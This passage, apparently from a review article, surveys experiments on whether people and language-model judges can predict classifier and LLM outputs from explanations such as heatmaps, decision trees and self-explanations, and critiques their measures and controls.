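The form of the explanation seems to have mattered more than the size of the model. People can remember a list of 40 words and apply it to a new review, while highlights show only what mattered in the review at hand. Nobody received a word list for the linear model, although one would have been easy to make and might have worked just as well, so the experiment can't show that BERT was easier to understand. Without explanations, people reversed the linear model's output on 15 percent of test reviews and BERT's on 12 percent, so the smaller model had no clear advantage either.

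### Small models as stand-ins for a network

If a small model can imitate a large one, people could simulate the small model instead. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) tested how well this works in *Rules or Weights?*, using a network that classified wines or mushrooms from six features. The 340 participants got an imitation of the network in the form of a linear model's weights, a decision tree, or a mixture of both. The researchers hid the imitation's output, so participants had to apply the weights or follow the tree themselves.

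Whether the tree or the weights helped people more depended on the data. For mushrooms, people with the tree in front of them predicted the network's output 79 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for people with the weights. For wine, people working from memory did better with the weights, at 72 percent against 64. Trees seem easy to follow but hard to remember, because accuracy with the tree fell by 11 to 15 points when it was out of sight, while accuracy with the weights didn't change significantly.

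Participants also had to reverse the network's output by changing a single feature. For wine, they succeeded 44 percent of the time with the weights and 27 percent with the tree. The tree only imitates the network, so a person could follow it perfectly and still be wrong about the network. People who changed a value just enough to cross one of the tree's exact thresholds often left the network's output unchanged.

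These figures describe people who could already read the explanations, because the researchers excluded another 300 who had failed a comprehension test.

### Image models: learning from examples and from heatmaps

In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) ran one of the first experiments of this kind on images. Their model answered questions about photographs, choosing from 1,000 possible answers. Each of 280 online workers saw 100 photographs with the same question, such as "What time is it?", and many of the workers had to predict the model's exact answer.

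Without practice, people correctly predicted the model's answer 21 percent of the time. Always guessing its most common answer to each question would have been right 31 percent of the time. But people who saw the model's real answer after each of 50 practice photographs reached 51 percent on the next 50. They had learned, for example, that it usually answered "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the photograph showed, and that it answered questions about the time with words like "daytime".

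Explanations did not significantly improve participants' predictions any further. The researchers tried bars showing the model's confidence in its top five answers, maps of the image regions and words it weighted most, and Grad-CAM, a method that draws a heatmap of the regions that most supported an answer. Some participants could see these explanations while making their test predictions, which, if anything, should have made the explanations look more useful.

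Later experiments found that heatmaps can help people predict a model's output when the model relies on something they wouldn't expect. Colin and colleagues tested 1,150 people on three image classifiers. They hid the explanations during the test and used different people for each condition, so practice alone couldn't make the explanations look helpful. One classifier separated huskies from wolves by looking at the background. By the last session, people who had studied Grad-CAM heatmaps predicted its output correctly 84 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for people who had seen no explanations. On a general-purpose classifier, with photographs chosen so that it was wrong on half of them, people who had studied heatmaps of any kind did no better than people who had seen no explanations.

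*VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) repeated this kind of test with 465 people, using newer explanations that mark the parts of an image the model's internal features respond to, and found the same pattern. For huskies and wolves, people's predictions in the last session were correct 91 percent of the time with explanations and 70 percent without. On a test of two species of fox, which was meant to help people understand the model's mistakes, none of the explanations improved people's predictions.

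### Guessing the true class

The husky classifier is a good test because knowing about animals doesn't help people predict its output. With most image classifiers, such knowledge helps a great deal, because a person who recognizes the animal will predict the output correctly whenever the model is right. An explanation that makes the animal easier to recognize would seem to make the model easier to predict.

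It can be hard to tell whether people are predicting a classifier's choice or judging the correct answer for themselves. *Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) presents a bird classifier that judges each part of a bird separately, and compares its explanations with those of three other methods in a pilot study with 33 people. For each photograph, participants saw four explanations, each giving the evidence for a different species, and picked the one they thought belonged to the bird's true species. The study did not ask them to predict the model, but afterwards calculated simulatability as the share of their answers that matched the model's choice. This share was 51.5 percent for the paper's own method and between 33.3 and 46.5 percent for the others.

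The cases where the model was wrong are the most informative, and the published percentages are enough to reconstruct the results for them. With Grad-CAM, participants matched the model's wrong choice in 14 of 50 cases, about what they would get by guessing among four options. Most of Grad-CAM's 38.4 percent score therefore came from cases where the model was right.

With the researchers' own method, participants matched the model's wrong choice in 23 of 50 cases, well above guessing. The explanations seemed to draw people toward the model's choice. However, people may have picked the explanation with the most convincing evidence, which would tend to be the one for the species the model had chosen. That would be a form of answer leakage. The researchers also didn't test whether the differences in simulatability between methods could be due to chance.

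### When the explanation is correct by design

Explanations of trained networks are approximations, so when people fail to predict a network's output, the explanation may have been wrong, or it may have been right and people couldn't use it. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, separated these possibilities by using a simulated classifier, so that they knew exactly why it produced each output.

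Their 200 participants saw wavy lines with one stretch highlighted. A peak in the relevant stretch meant class A, and a valley meant class B. The highlight showed where to look but not which class to choose, so it could stay on the screen during the test. The lines had no real-world meaning, so prior knowledge didn't help. In one group, the highlight covered the relevant stretch exactly. In the others, the researchers moved it so that it overlapped with that stretch by 85, 70 or 55 percent. Everyone practiced on 20 lines with feedback and then predicted 20 more.

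| Overlap with the right stretch | Average accuracy | People who agreed that they understood the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69% | 59% |
| 85% | 63% | not reported |
| 70% | 54% | 40% |
| 55% | 53% | 37% |

Accuracy was clearly lower with the 70 and 55 percent highlights than with a perfect one, and was close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. The drop in accuracy between the 100 and 85 percent highlights could be due to chance.

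Of the 51 people shown a perfect highlight, 23 were right at least 80 percent of the time, while many of the others did little better than guessing. Only 12 of those 23 could describe the rule correctly afterwards. The rule fits in a sentence and the highlight was perfect, so neither the model's size nor an inaccurate explanation can account for these failures. People had to discover the rule, whereas Lipton's criterion assumes that they already have it.

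This experiment also shows more clearly than Hase and Bansal's how ratings relate to accuracy. People's ratings of the explanations correlated with their accuracy only when the highlight was perfect, and then only modestly (0.28 to 0.43). With the worst highlights, more than a third of people still agreed that they understood how the AI worked. People usually can't check whether explanations of real networks are correct, so they can't tell whether their sense of understanding is reliable.

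## Language models: predicting them from their own explanations

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. For each token, it multiplies nearly every one of its weights by a number and adds the result to a total, so it performs about twice as many operations as it has weights. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the size of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 as 175 billion weights, which means about 350 billion operations per token. A person doing one operation every five seconds would need about 55,000 years for a single token. The model also has to process every token of the question, so a one-word answer to a ten-token question would take the person more than half a million years. Some newer models use only part of their weights for each token, but even with a hundredth of the operations,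 a single token would take 550 years.

Unlike the classifiers in earlier experiments, a language model can explain its answers in ordinary sentences. Researchers therefore test whether a person who reads the explanation can predict the model's answers to related questions, which is simulatability in the newer sense. Using related questions instead of the one already explained makes answer leakage less likely. An explanation that helps people predict the model may still not reflect its internal process, since an accurate description of the model's habits could help them just as well.

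### From an explanation to a prediction

The test that Chen and colleagues designed has five steps:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer. To "Is it hard to get a BLT in Casablanca?", GPT-4 answered yes, because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork, and a BLT contains bacon.
2. A language model reads the explanation and writes related questions, such as "Is it hard to find pork belly in Casablanca?"
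3. A person reads the original question, the answer and the explanation, and infers what the model will answer to the new question. Here, the natural inference is yes.
4. The model answers the new question. GPT-4 answered no.
5. The researchers compare the two answers, which in this case don't match.

GPT-4's explanation was sensible, but anyone who relied on it would have made the wrong prediction.

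In step 3, people have to accept the model's claims even if they are false. If a model has claimed that omnivores can use chopsticks, people should predict that it will also say pigs can. People can also answer that the explanation doesn't give them enough to make a prediction, and the researchers then drop the question. This is sometimes hard to judge. One model's explanation was that a monkey wouldn't outlive a human because monkeys live about 20 years and humans about 80. Some people thought this was enough to predict whether the model would say turtles can outlive sharks, and others didn't.

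Chen and colleagues give an explanation two scores. One is precision, the share of questions on which the person's inference matches the model's answer, counting only questions where the person can infer an answer. If a language model writes ten questions, people can infer an answer to six, and five of those inferences match the model's answers, precision is 5/6, or about 83 percent.

Generality measures how varied those questions are. It is one minus the average similarity between pairs of questions, which can be measured by shared words. Suppose a second question asks whether it is hard to find pepperoni in Casablanca. Leaving out words like "is" and "in", the two questions share three of their six different words ("hard", "find" and "Casablanca"), so their similarity is 0.5 and generality is also 0.5. An explanation about meat in general would apply to more varied questions than one about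 pork, so its generality would be higher.

The models in the experiment are now several generations old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. On yes-or-no questions that require combining several facts, precision was about 77 percent for GPT-3.5 and between 81 and 84 percent for GPT-4. Precision did not clearly depend on whether the model reasoned step by step before answering or justified its answer afterwards. People's ratings of an explanation's plausibility barely correlated with its precision (0.01 to 0.02). Similarly, ratings did not predict accuracy in Hase and Bansal's experiment.

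A precision of 80 percent is hard to interpret because nobody made predictions without the explanations. The models answered about 76 percent of the original questions correctly, so a person who simply knew the right answers might have scored nearly as well. The content of the explanations did matter, though, since precision fell from 83 to 38 percent when the researchers forced a model to justify the answer it had rejected.

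### Longer answers

Nobody can predict a whole paragraph word for word, even from a very good explanation, so Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, broke each explanation into separate points. If a model explained that a news summary should include the key event and a quotation, the researchers gave the model another article containing both and checked whether its new summary included them. Precision was the share of points that appeared in the new summary.

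By this measure, GPT-4 Turbo's explanations had a precision of 81 to 89 percent for news summaries, but only 51 to 59 percent for medical suggestions. Medical advice may be harder to anticipate because a small change in the question can lead to a completely different answer. For example, the advice for someone who gets chest pain during exercise might be to warm up properly, but if they add that they have started taking a high-caffeine supplement, it might be to stop taking it.

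These scores are weaker evidence about people than the yes-or-no results. Student annotators marked which points the new output contained, but did not have to predict it. The experiment therefore measured whether the model followed its own explanation. A model that follows its explanations should be easier to predict, but most news summaries would mention the key event anyway. The medical results are also less reliable because the language model that divided the explanations into points made errors in 13 out of 30.

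### A test with and without explanations

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, from January 2026, supplies the missing comparison. It covers GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, and uses StrategyQA, the set of yes-or-no questions that Chen and colleagues also used. The human part covered only GPT-4 and had 28 participants, all student volunteers, most of whom used language models often.

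The researchers took 50 questions and altered each in seven ways. Participants saw the original question, GPT-4's answer and an altered question, and predicted GPT-4's answer to the altered one. They then repeated the task with GPT-4's explanation of its original answer. Their overall accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent.

| Altered question | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
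| Written freely by a language model (three sets) | 53% | 53% |
| With a changed assumption | 36% | 40% |
| With a key word replaced | 76% | 80% |
| With an added fact | 76% | 82% |
| With a different quantifier, such as "some" for "all" | 82% | 84% |

With about 700 answers in each round, a gain of two points could easily be due to chance. Practice could also explain some of the gain, as in Hase and Bansal's experiment.

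The explanations made participants much more confident in their predictions of GPT-4, but not much more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

Some of the altered questions show why. GPT-4 had answered that Dustin Hoffman's Oscars couldn't replace the pins in a bowling alley because they have a different shape and weight, are meant as awards, and would be damaged by the game. The altered question supposed that the Oscars had been modified to the size, shape and weight of bowling pins. The reasons about shape and weight no longer apply, but the others still do, and the explanation doesn't indicate which reasons decided the answer. In another case, a participant switched from a correct prediction to a wrong one after reading a comparison between mail carriers and more dangerous jobs.

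Explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that the altered question clearly met or failed. When the altered question was almost the same as the original, people usually predicted the same answer and were right without any help.

### Where the judges differed from people

The same researchers also had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1 make the predictions. Explanations from GPT-4 raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by about 30 percentage points on average and that of GPT-4.1, the stronger judge, by about 17, compared with two points for people.

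Much of this difference comes from the scoring. People had to answer every question, but the judges could decline, and a declined question counted as wrong. On one set of questions, the stronger judge answered 59 percent without explanations and 80 percent with them. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 83 to 87 percent, but its overall score rose from 49 to 69 percent. If every declined question is counted as half right, the average result of a coin flip, the stronger judge's average gain falls to roughly 9 points and the weaker judge's to about 15.

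Even after this adjustment, explanations seem to have helped the judges more than they helped people. On the questions that people had answered, the weaker judge's predictions agreed with theirs about 60 percent of the time and the stronger judge's about 57 percent. Random guessing would give 50 percent agreement, and the stronger judge was no better than the weaker one as a stand-in for people.

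### Why researchers replace people with language models

Each explanation needs several test questions, and each question needs at least one person to answer it, preferably more. Chen and colleagues used three people per question, trained and screened them, and paid them about $18 an hour. They found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another, so they used GPT-4 alone for their second task, predicting which of two replies a model would judge more helpful. But on that task, people agreed with one another only slightly more than chance (0.27, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so matching them was a weak test of GPT-4.

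Larger experiments would be almost impossible with people. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions. Most pairs described two cases, such as two patients who might have heart disease, that differed in only one or two features. Predicting every answer with and without an explanation takes 252,000 guesses, which would take one person about two years of full-time work at a minute each. Five language models made all of these predictions instead.

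Explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on the model being predicted. Mayne and colleagues also divide the gain by the largest gain possible, which gives the share of mistakes eliminated. For example, a rise from 80 to 86 percent eliminates 30 percent of the mistakes. By this measure, explanations eliminated 11 to 37 percent of the predictors' mistakes.

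Most of that benefit didn't depend on the model explaining itself. Using the top three models of each family, such as GPT-5 or Claude 4.5, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The replacements eliminated 28 to 33 percent of the mistakes, compared with 30 to 36 percent for the models' own explanations, a small but consistent difference.

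In 5 to 15 percent of cases, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one such case, a self-driving car had to continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, reasoning that it should not take active measures when the numbers are equal. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve. Other failures were unavoidable, because a model can give different answers to the same question on different runs. For one model, even a predictor that always knew the most likely answer would have eliminated only 78 percent of the mistakes.

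Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, also found that much of the benefit of reading one model's explanations carried over to predicting other models. Three small models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and a language-model judge predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. Reading Llama 3's step-by-step reasoning raised the judge's exact matches by 24 points for Llama 3 and by an average of 18 points for the other two models. The reasoning must therefore have helped the judge partly by clarifying the passage. A person might benefit from this too, but would learn more about the passage than about the model. Hong and Roth leave open how closely the judge's results match what people would do.

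### Simulators that bypass the explanation

A language model can also predict another model by doing the task itself. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, from September 2026, tested this with classifiers of texts such as movie reviews, news stories and short biographies. The classifier was wrong on half of the test items, as in Hase and Bansal's forward test.

A simulator given only a description of the task and the names of the classes, with no explanations or examples of the classifier's output, scored above 70 percent on several datasets. To score 70 percent, it must have given the same wrong label as the classifier on at least 40 percent of the classifier's mistakes, probably because the same texts misled both models. Choosing items that the model gets wrong is therefore a weaker safeguard with language models than it seems.

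Adding explanations changed few of the simulators' predictions. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method explained the "dentist" class with words that counted against it, such as "Scholarship" and "Professor". Another used words that counted for it, such as "Dentistry" and "teeth". Simulators scored 71.2 percent with either method, although a person would probably find the second list much more useful.

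One remedy is to hide the class names behind labels like "Class_0", so that a simulator can't answer from general knowledge. But this creates a different problem, which the researchers showed by testing an "explanation" that only named the hidden class. A simulator told that "Class_0" means "surgeon" can go back to classifying the biographies itself. This explanation contains nothing about how the classifier works, yet it scored higher than every real method they tested.

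The simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and didn't reason before answering. Larger ones might make better use of explanations. The experiment also didn't involve language models explaining their own answers, so it doesn't show that simulators in the other studies bypassed the explanations.

A simulator's accuracy can't be credited to an explanation without a comparison. The minimum is to compare it with the same simulator's accuracy when given no explanation. A stricter comparison uses either an explanation that should be no help in understanding the model, such as a bare class name, or an explanation written by a different model. In Mayne and colleagues' results, accuracy with the model's own explanations easily exceeds accuracy with none, but it is only a few points higher than in the stricter comparison.

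A gain that passes both tests is evidence that the explanation contains information about the model, but people may not be able to use it. They might overlook a detail that a simulator picks up, as the January results suggest. They might also gain more than a simulator does, because a simulator that already knows the task has less to learn from an explanation. Researchers can check for either possibility by giving people a sample of the same questions under the same guessing rules.
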